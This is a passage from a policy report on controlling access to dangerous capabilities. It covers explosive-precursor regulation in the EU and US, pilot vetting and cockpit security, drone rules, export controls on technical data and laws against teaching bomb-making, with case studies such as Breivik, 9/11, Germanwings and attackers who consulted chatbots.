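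The question about alternatives is unusual in licensing and seems particularly useful, because it does not depend on judging anyone's character. Vetting can miss a dangerous person with a clean record. But if a weaker product cleans a swimming pool just as well, nobody needs the stronger one for that, whatever their intentions.

Private buyers must show the seller their licence and proof of identity, and the seller records the purchase on the licence. Businesses, including farms, do not need a licence, but the seller must identify the person placing the order, record details of the business and ask what the chemical is for. Sellers must keep this information for 18 months so that inspectors and the police can examine it.

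Sellers also have to report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours, whether or not they complete the sale. Warning signs include a buyer who cannot explain the intended use or refuses to prove their identity, and sellers may turn such buyers away. Sellers must also report significant thefts and losses. These controls depend on sales staff, so firms must train them and tell them which products contain regulated chemicals.

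Online marketplaces have the same duty to detect and report suspicious transactions. They must also take steps to help sellers on their sites comply with the rules on checking buyers. This duty is lighter than the advance check on sellers that European Parliament committees backed for drug precursors in 2026.

Evidence on the results of the 2013 law is thin, and nobody knows how many attacks it prevented. According to the National Academies, early evidence suggested that the controls had reduced the amount of precursors on the market and made it easier for authorities to investigate suspicious incidents, but had also caused some harm to lawful users and businesses. Attacks with homemade explosives continued after the law took effect in 2014. The European Commission lists attacks in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London in 2017, and Lyon in 2019.

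The 2019 regulation required the Commission to evaluate it by February 2026, and the Commission consulted the public between March and June 2025. *ProtectEU* (2026), the Commission's counter-terrorism plan from late February, described the review as still under way. The plan also mentions a separate evaluation of the EU's fireworks law, which found that unauthorised people could easily get high-risk professional fireworks. Europe therefore shares some of the United States' problems with explosive materials that attackers can buy ready-made.

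### Comparing bans, licences and registries

The National Academies committee compared three ways of controlling sales to private buyers. Under a ban, only businesses can buy the chemical. Under a licensing system, private buyers can also buy it if the authorities have vetted them, while under a registry, anyone can buy it by showing official identification and signing for the purchase. The committee assumed that each control would have the same supporting measures, such as training for shop staff and inspections. It published its rankings in *Assessing Possible Control Strategies* (2018), another chapter of the report.

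| Effect | Ban | Licence | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making it harder for attackers to buy | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Tracking purchases and linking them together | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Early warning from vetting | None | Yes | None |
| Cost of running the system | Lowest | Highest | Middle |
| Demands on the police | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Sales lost to lawful buyers | Most | Middle | Fewest |

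The committee rated a licence equal to or better than a registry on every benefit it considered. The choice between a licence and a ban is less clear. A ban blocks more purchases, but it gives the authorities fewer records of who wants a dangerous chemical and why. A licence application can itself be a warning, and the authorities can refuse it before the applicant buys anything.

These rankings are the committee's judgements, not measurements. The committee could not say how much better one option was than another, or whether an option's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Bombings are too rare for simple before-and-after comparisons to show whether a control works. A year without bombings might mean that the control worked, that nobody was planning an attack, or that attackers chose another method.

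The committee also considered adding training, outreach and voluntary reporting without any new restrictions. Some European countries already use mystery shopping, mainly to educate retailers. Officials pose as customers and then tell the shop how its staff did. The committee expected such measures to improve security somewhat, but thought retailers would probably take legal duties more seriously than voluntary ones. It left out warning labels because would-be bombers might use them to identify which products to buy.

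### Substitution in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland's experience shows the limits of controlling one chemical at a time. In regulations of May 1972, the British government restricted ammonium nitrate and another chemical on the grounds that people were likely to use them unlawfully as explosives. Bomb-makers adapted, and in February 1996 a minister, John Wheeler, told Parliament that fertiliser based on ammonium nitrate was still the most common ingredient in terrorist bombs in Northern Ireland. According to his answer (Hansard, *Terrorist Bombs*, 1996), the 1972 rules required a licence only for the stronger grades.

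The National Academies concluded that controlling chemicals individually had allowed the Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group, to change its methods without reducing the damage it caused. They recommended controlling many chemicals together. They identified 28 explosive precursors of concern, and all ten in the highest-priority group were on sale online.

The Provisional IRA was unusually good at adapting because it had experienced bomb-makers, years to experiment and supporters on both sides of a land border. A lone attacker who cannot buy a chemical his instructions call for may give up or build something that fails. The Northern Irish evidence therefore probably overstates how easily an individual without expert help would find a substitute.

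Restrictions can also lead attackers to choose other weapons. The National Academies warned that these might be more damaging than explosives, though they could also be less damaging. Recent attackers have used knives, guns and vehicles, which require no knowledge of chemistry. A control on precursors still saves lives if the substitute kills fewer people, but a fall in bombings alone would not prove that lives were saved.

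### A bomber with a farm business

In July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian far-right extremist, set off a fertiliser bomb in Oslo that killed eight people and injured more than 200. He then killed 69 people at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. To get the fertiliser, he had set up a farming company and rented a farm, so suppliers saw a plausible order from a new farmer.

Vetting would probably not have stopped Anders Breivik. The Norwegian authorities had already let him buy the pistol and rifle he used on Utøya, and he had no record of violence or extremism that would have led them to refuse. Norway now bans private purchases of restricted precursors, but a similar ban in 2011 would have exempted him as a farmer. The National Academies cited the Oslo bombing as a reason governments may need to verify that businesses are genuine, and noted that European officials had struggled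 to distinguish commercial buyers from private ones.

Great Britain has since tightened its checks on businesses. According to *Background to the precursors regulations*, by the fertiliser company Yara, farmers and other business customers have had to show photo identification when ordering ammonium nitrate fertiliser since October 2023. If they refuse, the company declines the sale and reports it to the police. The Northern Ireland Office's *Explosives Precursors Consultation Document* (2025) proposed similar rules for Northern Ireland, and the government published the regulations in May 2026.

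Breivik used his own name, so photo identification would not have helped investigators identify him. Suppliers would have done better to compare his order with what his farm could use, or to check whether he was growing anything. These checks take agricultural knowledge and perhaps a visit, so requiring them for every customer would be expensive. Suppliers could reserve them for new businesses that order unusual products or amounts.

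Norwegian customs had passed Breivik's name to the security police months before the attack, among dozens of others, because he had bought a small amount of a chemical from an online seller in Poland. The security police did not investigate him in that time. An independent commission concluded in 2012 that they could have become aware of him with better working methods, but it did not find that they could have been expected to stop him. Sellers' reports face the same difficulty, because a single purchase may mean little until someone has the time to compare it with the buyer's other orders.

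### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, asking about explosives, ammunition and where to buy what he needed. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the answers contained information already public and included warnings against illegal activity.

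The chatbot probably saved him some time, but there is little sign that it let him do anything he couldn't have done without it. He had long military experience, and his vehicle contained fireworks and fuel, which ordinary customers can buy. An ATF official said the device was less sophisticated than he would have expected from someone with that background.

Few of the checks described so far would have caught Livelsberger. The Safe Explosives Act does not require a federal permit for consumer fireworks, and a soldier with his record would probably have passed vetting. Stricter rules on fireworks and exploding targets, which he had also asked ChatGPT about, might have made his purchases slower and more conspicuous. A short waiting period might also have helped, since he bought his guns only two days before the attack and intended to die. British limits on painkiller packs seem to have saved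 lives by slightly delaying people in a crisis. But Livelsberger's attack was a different kind of act, and he could still have used the guns.

Controls on materials had a clearer chance to intervene before the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The explosion killed the bomber, Guy Bartkus, and injured four other people. Federal prosecutors said that his bomb contained ammonium nitrate and that an acquaintance, Daniel Park, had sent him large amounts of it. They also said that Bartkus had asked an AI chat program about powerful explosions months before the bombing, a few days before Park visited him. Park died in custody in June 2025, before the allegations could be tested at trial.

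It is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. According to prosecutors, Park and Bartkus shared an interest in explosives and experimented together, and the kind of bomb they discussed had been public knowledge for decades. The chatbot may have answered questions that they would otherwise have typed into a search engine. The fertiliser was essential, and Park bought it without needing a federal licence.

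Under the European regulation, Park would have needed a lawful reason for wanting the fertiliser and, in countries where private buyers can get a licence, he would have needed one. The American programme that Congress ordered in 2008 might also have helped if it covered small online orders. Checking his name against the terrorist watch list would probably have found nothing, but a record of repeated purchases by someone with no farm could have given a seller or an investigator reason to ask questions. Prosecutors traced the shipments after the bombing, so at least some of the relevant records existed, but nobody had a duty to put them together beforehand.

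In both cases the attackers still had to buy their materials, and the purchases exposed them to a possible check. This could change if AI gives lone attackers more of the adaptability that the Provisional IRA had. In its 2018 report, the National Academies committee listed as an open research question how much expertise a person would need to get around a control on a particular precursor. A model that suggests workable substitutes would reduce the expertise needed. The European Commission wrote in February 2026 that people were already misusing generative AI to produce instruction manuals for attacks, though it did not say whether these worked better than older manuals.

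AI could also help a buyer invent a convincing reason for an order. Facts that can be checked independently are harder to fake, such as whether the buyer's farm exists and what the buyer has ordered from other suppliers. The European regulation requires sellers to collect some of this information, but each seller sees only its own sales. A shared record of purchases would link these sales and help investigators, but it would also let the state monitor many gardeners and farmers who have done nothing wrong.

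## Vetting pilots and securing aircraft

A bomb-maker can learn alone from a manual, but before September 2001 someone who wanted to fly an airliner into a building generally had to find a flight school. That brought him into contact with instructors, examiners and, if he came from abroad, visa officers. Any of them might have stopped him, although looking for attackers was not their job.

### What the September 2001 hijackers learned

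A pilot licence certifies that the holder can fly safely. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these licences, which it calls certificates. To get a basic private licence, a student usually has to fly at least 40 hours, pass a written exam and pass a test flight with an examiner. Most pilots also need a medical certificate, and they take further tests to fly by instruments or for pay. Like other professional exams, these tests do not assess whether an applicant intends harm, and before September 2001 the FAA did not routinely check applicants for terrorist links.

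Four of the 19 hijackers trained as pilots. *The Attack Looms*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes how Mohamed Atta and Marwan al Shehhi started lessons in Florida in the summer of 2000. They passed their private pilot test by mid-August and their commercial tests in December, then moved on to simulators of large jets. Along the way they failed an instrument exam and fought an instructor for the controls, but they went back to their previous school. Another hijacker, Hani Hanjour, already had an American commercial licence. An instructor on a Boeing 737 simulator found his work well below standard and discouraged him from continuing, but he finished the course.

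The difficulty of the training did stop two of their colleagues from becoming pilots. Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar could not learn enough English to follow the lessons and had given up by the end of May 2000. Instructors remembered that they wanted to learn to control an aircraft in the air but took no interest in taking off or landing. A hijacker who seizes an airliner in flight needs neither skill, so a full licence course covers more than he has to know. Both men still took part in the attack as hijackers who did not fly the planes.

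Visa officers repeatedly refused a visa to another would-be pilot, Ramzi Binalshibh, who had sent a deposit to a Florida flight school. They refused mainly because he could not show strong enough ties to Germany or Yemen to ensure that he would leave the United States, so immigration control prevented this misuse by accident. The clearest warning came from flight school staff in Minnesota, who told the FBI in August 2001 about Zacarias Moussaoui, an inexperienced student who wanted to train on a jumbo jet simulator. Immigration agents arrested him, but the FBI did not uncover the plot in time.

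### Vetting the people who learn to fly

In November 2001 Congress made vetting a condition of flight training for foreigners. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has run the vetting programme since 2004 and issued its final rules, *Flight Training Security Program*, in 2024. Foreign citizens need clearance before they train in the United States or train abroad for an American licence. TSA checks their identity documents and fingerprints against terrorism, criminal and immigration records. The rules exempt trainees the Defense Department has endorsed.

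TSA used to repeat the assessment for each course. Since July 2024, one assessment, which normally costs $140, has been valid for up to five years. During that time TSA keeps checking the trainee against terrorist watch lists, and an FBI service can alert it to new criminal records. The new system is cheaper for trainees and probably safer, because TSA can withdraw its approval when new information appears.

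Flight schools must also check whether each student is a US citizen, train staff to recognise suspicious behaviour and name a security coordinator whom TSA can reach at any hour. According to FAA's *TSA Flight Training Security Program Update* (2025), even schools that train US citizens must register. These duties are meant to make reports like the one about Moussaoui more likely.

TSA reports that its vetting has identified potential threats since 2004, including some people who already held pilot licences. Nobody can tell how many of them would have done harm. The programme has also missed people it should have checked. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told TSA to identify foreigners who had received FAA licences without an assessment and to find out why. TSA and the FAA have since begun exchanging data.

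American citizens can still learn to fly without this vetting. In January 2002 a 15-year-old student pilot, apparently inspired by the September 11 attacks, stole a small aircraft and crashed it into a skyscraper in Tampa, Florida, killing only himself. Vetting would probably have found little on someone so young, but his case shows that citizenship does not reliably indicate intent.

Some checks continue after training, whatever the pilot's nationality. In *Strange Occurrences Highlight Insider Threat to Aviation Security*, a briefing for Congress, Elias (2018) explains that the authorities continuously compare the FAA's records of pilots and mechanics with the terrorist watch list. The FAA can revoke a licence, but the former holder still knows how to fly.

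### Keeping people away from the controls

After the 2001 attacks, regulators required airlines to fit cockpit doors that resist force. A locked door keeps a passenger out whether or not he knows how to fly a plane. It is weakest when a pilot has to open it during a flight, so the FAA's *Installation and Operation of Flightdeck Installed Physical Secondary Barriers* (2023) requires a second barrier on new airliners. Airways reports that the rule covers passenger aircraft built after 25 August 2025 and that airlines need not modify older ones. The deadline for new deliveries was 31 July 2026, and JetBlue asked for another year for its Airbus A220s because no certified barrier would be ready in time (AVweb, *JetBlue Seeks FAA Extension Over A220 Cockpit Barrier Delay*).

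Airports limit access with background checks and badges. Elias traces the criminal checks on American airport workers to December 1987, when a former airline employee shot his old boss and both pilots on a flight in California. All 43 people on board died. Checks against terrorist watch lists followed in 2001. At most large airports, a badge now opens only the areas a worker needs to enter.

TSA has had more trouble with searches of workers. In 2023 it ordered airports to do more of them, but in 2025 a federal appeals court directed it to use the normal public rulemaking procedure. TSA then let airports stop preparing for a requirement to buy explosive-detection equipment. *Summary of TSA's July Conference Call for Airport Stakeholders* (2026), from AAAE, an association of airport managers, describes the new rulemaking as still under way.

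Vetting foreign trainees is the only one of these measures that limits who can learn to fly, and it does not cover books, home simulators or online videos. Doors, barriers and badges limit who can reach the controls, and so do continuous checks on licence holders, but only if employers and airports act on the results.

### A ground worker who flew without a licence

On 10 August 2018 Richard Russell, a 28-year-old ground worker for Horizon Air, took an empty 76-seat turboprop from Seattle-Tacoma International Airport. He flew it for more than an hour before deliberately crashing on a small island, and was the only person killed. According to FBI findings published by GeekWire (2018), Russell took off 14 minutes after he first boarded. He had no formal flight training, and investigators found no conclusive evidence of informal training. His job had made him familiar with parts of the aircraft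 and its starting procedure, and he had searched online for instructional videos.

Russell's flight shows how much less a person needs to know to misuse an aircraft than to earn a licence. Pilots spend much of their training on bad weather, emergencies and landings because they have to get their passengers down safely. Russell carried no passengers and did not have to land, but he controlled the aircraft well enough to have killed many people had he wanted to. One flight cannot show how many untrained people could do the same, and Russell had an advantage over most of them because he worked around these aircraft every day.

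The airport had unusually strict controls. Reiter (2018) told Congress in *Statement of Wendy Reiter, Director, Airport Security, Port of Seattle* that workers went through regular background checks and that secure doors required both a badge and a fingerprint. Since 2017 the airport had also screened workers with metal detectors when they entered the secure parts of the terminals. Russell passed through a staff checkpoint that afternoon without any irregularity. According to the FBI, he does not appear to have broken any security rule until he took the aircraft.

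Bush reported in *Sea-Tac's security challenge* that about 12,600 people had access to aircraft at the airport. Background checks could hardly have predicted what Russell did. He told air traffic controllers that he had not known anything was wrong with him until then, and the FBI never found a clear motive.

A lock on the aircraft might have stopped Russell. After the theft, security experts suggested engine-start codes or throttle locks, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. But every mechanic and pilot who needs the aircraft would still need a way to unlock it, and some of them are dangerous too. Three days after Russell's flight, a corporate pilot who was on bail after an arrest for domestic violence stole a business jet and crashed it into his own house in Utah.

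### A licensed pilot behind a locked door

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then kept the door locked and set the aircraft to descend. It hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, records that he was a qualified pilot with 919 hours of flying and a current medical certificate.

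The captain could not get back in because the door was designed to keep out anyone the person inside did not want to admit, so the stronger door had made the insider more dangerous. The investigators wrote, "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." Regulators had assumed that the threat would come from the cabin and had not fully considered a pilot who meant harm.

Doctors had identified the co-pilot's risk of relapse years earlier. He had suffered a severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate stated that a relapse would make it invalid. He fell ill again in December 2014, about five months after his last aviation medical. Until the next one, the system relied on him to report any illness. Instead, he consulted several private doctors, one of whom diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash and recommended hospital treatment. None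 of them told the authorities or the airline. He withheld some of his sick notes and flew on days when he was officially unfit for work.

The threat of losing his licence, which is meant to deter misconduct, probably made the co-pilot less likely to come forward. The BEA calculated that he would have faced costs of €60,000 and a loss of income that his insurance did not cover. His doctors also had reason to keep quiet. Under German law, they faced up to a year in prison for breaking confidentiality, and the exception for imminent danger was vague. Canada, Israel and Norway require doctors to report such cases.

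Most specialists whom the BEA consulted opposed psychiatric tests for every pilot. Psychosis can begin without warning, and a patient who wants to keep flying can hide it. The BEA instead recommended closer follow-up of pilots with a known psychiatric history, clearer reporting rules for doctors, support from fellow pilots, and less severe financial consequences for pilots who admit they are ill.

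Three days after the crash, the European aviation regulator recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times. The BEA thought this would make a suicide harder but not prevent it. In 1994 a Moroccan captain crashed an airliner on purpose while his co-pilot sat beside him. The rule also lets another person who might be dangerous into the cockpit, and German airlines abandoned it in 2017.

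Grounding the co-pilot would have worked only if Germanwings had also kept him away from its aircraft. The BEA lists a 1999 case in which an Air Botswana pilot who had lost his licence for medical reasons deliberately crashed one of the airline's aircraft at Gaborone airport, with no one else on board. AI advice would have added nothing to what either pilot already knew, though it might have replaced Russell's videos.

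### Drones that almost anyone can fly

Small drones take little skill to fly. A typical consumer model can hold its position in a breeze and return to its starting point by itself, so a beginner can learn the basics in minutes. Regulators had to decide what to require of pilots when software did most of the flying.

In 2016 the FAA introduced a remote pilot certificate for people who fly small drones for work. Applicants must be at least 16 and pass a multiple-choice exam on subjects such as airspace and weather, but not a flying test. TSA vets them before they receive the certificate. Hobbyists need only complete a free online test meant mainly to teach them the rules. Some states also license services that use drones, such as surveying, and these rules have led to court cases about free speech. Shops can sell a drone without asking for any of these qualifications, so the certificate is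 a weak barrier to misuse.

The FAA therefore also regulates the device. Its Remote ID rule, which it has fully enforced since March 2024, requires most drones to broadcast an identifying number, their position and that of the operator or take-off point. People nearby can receive the signal, but only the authorities can match the number to a registered owner. Remote ID removes anonymity much as numbers on taxis do in Friedman's description. It helps police find a careless operator, but someone planning an attack has good reason not to comply.

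Enforcement has been light. The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, though some are mistaken. Between October 2022 and June 2024, it proposed penalties totaling about $341,000 against 27 people. The Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that police forces it interviewed knew little about Remote ID, so many operators may have faced little risk even when their drones were broadcasting.

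Manufacturers can go further with geofencing, software that stops a drone from entering a restricted area. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, introduced no-fly zones in 2013. Fortune (2015) reported on a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in the United States, but the bill stalled and DJI's system remained voluntary.

DJI withdrew its enforced no-fly zones in the United States on 13 January 2025, after similar changes in Europe. Its app now shows official FAA data and warns operators near restricted areas (DJI (2025)), but no longer stops them from flying over places such as airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires (Engadget, *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*). Four days before the change, a drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and put it out of service. The drone's operator, who later pleaded guilty, had been careless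 rather than malicious. Geofencing is best at preventing careless flights, since a determined attacker could choose another maker's drone. DJI presented the change as consistent with the aims of Remote ID, which helps the authorities find an operator but cannot keep a drone out of an area as a geofence can.

Only a few federal agencies could lawfully stop drones in the air until 18 December 2025, when President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of a defence law (Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*). The Act extends this power to state and local police and to prison authorities, who have to deal with drones that smuggle in contraband. A federal rule of July 2026 lets these agencies detect and track drones and, in some cases, disable or seize them (Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule*, 2026). Officers need federal training and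 approved equipment before they can use the new powers, which is a stricter requirement than the government sets for flying a drone.

During the 2026 football World Cup, the FAA closed the airspace around matches and some fan events. Operators who flew there without permission risked confiscation, criminal charges or penalties of up to $100,000, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Federal grants of $500 million across 2026 and 2027 are paying for counter-drone work (SecurityInfoWatch's *2026 Safer Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense*).

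These powers can be used even if the pilot lies or the manufacturer won't cooperate, but they protect only places where trained officers and equipment are ready. Some methods also interfere with radio signals. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, has asked the communications regulator to reconsider its support for these methods, partly because of how the regulator interpreted the law on jamming.

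The United States has therefore shifted much of its control of drones from the pilot to the airspace. Controls on the device are weaker, since Remote ID only identifies drones and the strongest built-in limit was voluntary, and DJI later removed it. The authorities can also still catch an attacker when he tries to get the other things he needs. In November 2024 the FBI arrested Skyler Philippi, a Tennessee man whom prosecutors accused of planning to attack an electricity substation with a drone carrying explosives. He already had a drone but went to undercover agents for the explosives.

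## Export controls and laws against teaching dangerous skills

American law rarely requires people to get clearance before they learn something, though it does require this of foreign flight students. Export law applies a similar idea to many other skills. An engineer may need a licence to tell a foreigner how to make a sensitive product, even if no product changes hands. A criminal law also punishes people who teach bomb-making for use in a violent crime. Both laws must comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and neither can make public information secret again.

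### What export law counts as technology

The State Department controls exports of weapons and other military equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Both agencies' rules cover information as well as goods.

The State Department's rules call this information "technical data", which the current regulation (eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*) defines to include any information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a military item. The Commerce Department's rules use the word "technology" for information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. *Technology Definitions*, from the Defense Department agency DTSA, notes that technology can take any form, including speech, so a conversation can be an export. Whether the exporter needs a licence usually depends on the technology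 and the destination country.

Even within the United States, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national legally counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A laboratory in Ohio may therefore need a licence to show a Chinese engineer a process that it can freely show an American. Foreigners with permanent US residence count as Americans for this purpose.

Large exclusions protect science and teaching. Technical data does not include public information or the general principles that schools and universities commonly teach. The Commerce Department's rules also exclude published technology and the results of fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Researchers lose that exclusion if they accept commercial or security restrictions on publishing.

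J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, went to prison for this kind of release. While working on an Air Force project to develop technology for military drones, he let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student see restricted data. A jury convicted him of export offences in 2008, and he received a four-year sentence. Prosecutors did not have to show that either student meant harm, because the rules depend on nationality and subject matter.

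Export refusals are rare compared with the volume of trade. EU countries authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024 and refused 487 transactions on security grounds, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). This count probably understates the effect of the controls, since companies that expect a refusal may never apply.

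### The same explanation in a paper, a training room and a chatbot

Suppose an engineer at an American company knows how to apply a coating that lets turbine blades survive greater heat, and the Commerce Department restricts this technology. If she describes the process in a journal that anyone can read, the department's rules don't cover the published description. Her employer may object to losing a trade secret, but a foreign arms manufacturer can study the paper without a licence.

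If she instead explains the unpublished process to a foreign engineer who visits her factory, the company may need a licence first. It could need one for a Chinese visitor but not for a British one. She can explain the process to an American colleague without a licence, even if he plans to sell it or use it to hurt someone. She can also explain her published paper to the Chinese visitor without a licence, as long as she adds nothing controlled. The State Department's rules for military items are stricter. They can require approval for training a foreigner even if everything the trainer says is already public, because they treat the help itself as an export.

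A chatbot could give the visitor the same explanation. If it only restates the published paper, the Commerce Department's exclusion still applies. If the company has connected the chatbot to its private files, an answer that reveals the unpublished process to a foreign employee is a release much like the engineer's. The rules are harder to apply to a public chatbot that works out the process without having seen it. Its answer to one user is not a publication, and the content may match the definition of controlled technology, but nobody at the AI company chose to disclose it or knew the user's nationality. The rules assume that exporters know what information they hold and can find out who is receiving it.

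Even if applied carefully, these rules would do little against misuse by individuals, because they do not restrict what one American may tell another and they exempt published material, the source of much of AI models' knowledge. The stricter rule on military training comes closest to addressing what a chatbot adds, which is patient tutoring that can make public information much more useful.

### Attempts to hold back text and code

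In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The journalist Howard Morland had written it from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without access to classified documents. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, and the government argued that this applied to Morland's work. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that only a country with large resources could build such a bomb, but he thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine might contribute to nuclear war.

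That September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in November. The injunction had lasted about six months, and the publicity had encouraged other people to look for the secret. There is no public evidence that the article helped any country build a bomb, which is unsurprising because the materials and factories are much harder to get than the idea.

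Export controls on encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, lasted longer. In the early 1990s the State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition because it could hide the communications of foreign governments and criminals. In 1994 the department let people export a textbook that contained encryption code but refused permission for a disk with the same code, although anyone abroad could type it in from the book.

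Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code, the form in which programmers write software, is speech, and a panel of appeals judges agreed in 1999. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 before the court could decide. People could then generally post encryption source code online if they notified the government. By then foreign companies were also selling strong encryption, so the controls were costing American firms sales without keeping the technology from many people.

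The Dutch government had a better chance to withhold dangerous information, because it could act before publication. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. A US advisory board asked him and another team to leave details out of their papers, then changed its advice in March 2012. Dutch officials told Fouchier that sending his paper to the American journal *Science* would be an export under EU dual-use law. He applied for a licence under protest, received it in April 2012 and published the full paper in June.

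Fouchier's hospital challenged the licence requirement, arguing that EU law exempted basic scientific research and information in the public domain. A Dutch court rejected this argument in 2013, partly because the work had a practical aim. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, because Fouchier already had his licence, and did not settle whether the exemptions covered his work. Governments had shown that they could require a scientist to seek permission, but they had still allowed the research to be published in full.

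Computer files for printed guns give more help than a paper because a 3D printer can make parts directly from them. In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed posted files for a 3D-printed plastic pistol. Users downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department told the group to take them down. The group sued, and in 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let it publish. A federal judge blocked that arrangement after several states objected. The Commerce Department later took over control of most such files, and since 2021 it has required a licence to post online any file that a printer can use directly to make a gun or its main part.

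That rule is a deliberate exception to the exclusion for published information. People can still write about how guns work. The rule restricts only files that a machine can follow with little skill from the user. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, because a file that requires little understanding to use is more like a product. But copies of the original files had been circulating for years, so the rule can at most limit new designs and make the old ones slightly harder to find.

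### Teaching bomb-making as a crime

A different approach is to leave the information unrestricted and punish people who pass it on for a violent purpose. Congress did this in 1999 with 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which covers teaching someone to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do so. Either act is a crime if the person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the particular recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

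*United States v. Arthur* (2025), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, shows how the law can be used against a tutor. Christopher Arthur sold manuals and videos on fighting off a tyrannical government. After a fatal incident involving one of his customers in 2020, the FBI found 14 live pipe bombs in the customer's home that matched descriptions in Arthur's manuals. The FBI then sent an informant to Arthur, who told him that federal agents had visited the informant's house and that he wanted to be ready when they came back. Arthur spent three hours teaching the informant how to defend the house, including with explosives.

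Prosecutors based the teaching charge on that private lesson, in which the student had explained his purpose, rather than on the manuals, which Arthur had sold to people whose plans he may not have known. He received 20 years for the lesson and five more for a firearms offence.

Arthur argued on appeal that the law restricts so much legitimate speech that courts should strike it down entirely. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument two to one, holding that the law mostly covers speech that forms part of a crime, which the First Amendment does not protect, and that the knowledge requirement keeps it narrow. Judge Roger Gregory dissented. According to Law360's *4th Circ. Upholds 25-Year Sentence For Bomb Instruction*, he objected that the law covers anything "pertaining in part" to an explosive and can punish a speaker who does not intend to commit a crime. He also took seriously Arthur's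 concern that military instructors and physics teachers might be afraid to teach. The majority's answer seems stronger for ordinary classes, since a teacher rarely knows that a particular student is planning an attack.

Public videos are a harder test for laws against teaching dangerous skills. In May 2026 a grand jury indicted Jordan Derrick, a Missouri man who allegedly posted step-by-step videos on making explosives. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Missouri (*Sweet Springs, Missouri Man Indicted for Engaging in Business of Manufacturing Explosives*), the videos had been downloaded by Shamsud-Din Jabbar, who killed 14 people in New Orleans on 1 January 2025 by driving a truck into a crowd. The bombs Jabbar had placed did not go off. Prosecutors also mention a man whose Missouri home exploded in May 2026 and who said he had learned from online tutorials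 believed to be Derrick's.

These are allegations, and proving the charge about the videos may be difficult. Military Times' *Sapper turned influencer charged for bomb making tutorials* (2026) quotes a gun blogger who argues that the videos never called for violence and that Derrick probably knew nothing of Jabbar's plan. It also cites a lawyer who calls convictions for posting bomb instructions "extremely rare". The other three charges, for making explosives without a licence and possessing illegal devices or parts, do not depend on what Derrick's viewers meant to do, so the licensing rules may be the more reliable way to stop someone like him.

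British law requires less proof of intent. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, a person can go to prison for collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless they have a reasonable excuse. Police can therefore act before a suspect buys any materials, but researchers and curious people may have to explain what they read.

The American law is hard to apply to chatbots. A human tutor who hears a student describe a planned attack knows about it, but a user can describe the same plan to a chatbot without any employee reading it. It is unclear whether a court would find that the company knew. If the user hides their purpose, as most attackers presumably would, nobody else has the knowledge the law requires. The law can still punish a person who uses a chatbot to prepare lessons for someone else's attack.

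### Whether a licence can limit professional advice

Governments could also try to control dangerous advice through professional licensing, for example by letting only licensed chemists or doctors answer certain questions. American courts have disagreed about how far such laws can go, mostly in cases unrelated to misuse.

*360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter* (Fourth Circuit, 2024) concerned Michael Jones, a self-taught drone photographer in North Carolina who wanted to sell aerial maps and 3D models from which customers could take measurements. The state licensing board said this was land surveying, which requires a licence, though it did not object to aerial pictures without measurements. Someone with only a high school diploma can need nine years of supervised experience to qualify for the licence.

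Jones argued that a map is speech. The Fourth Circuit held that the licensing law was aimed at professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally. It gave weight to the legal and economic consequences of a wrong measurement, the private setting, and the lack of any sign that the state was suppressing unpopular views. The same court had earlier struck down a licence requirement for tour guides in Charleston, who spoke on public streets and whose mistakes did no comparable damage. Once a court classifies a law as regulating conduct, the state need only show a reasonable fit with a substantial interest, and it can rely on common sense instead of specific evidence.

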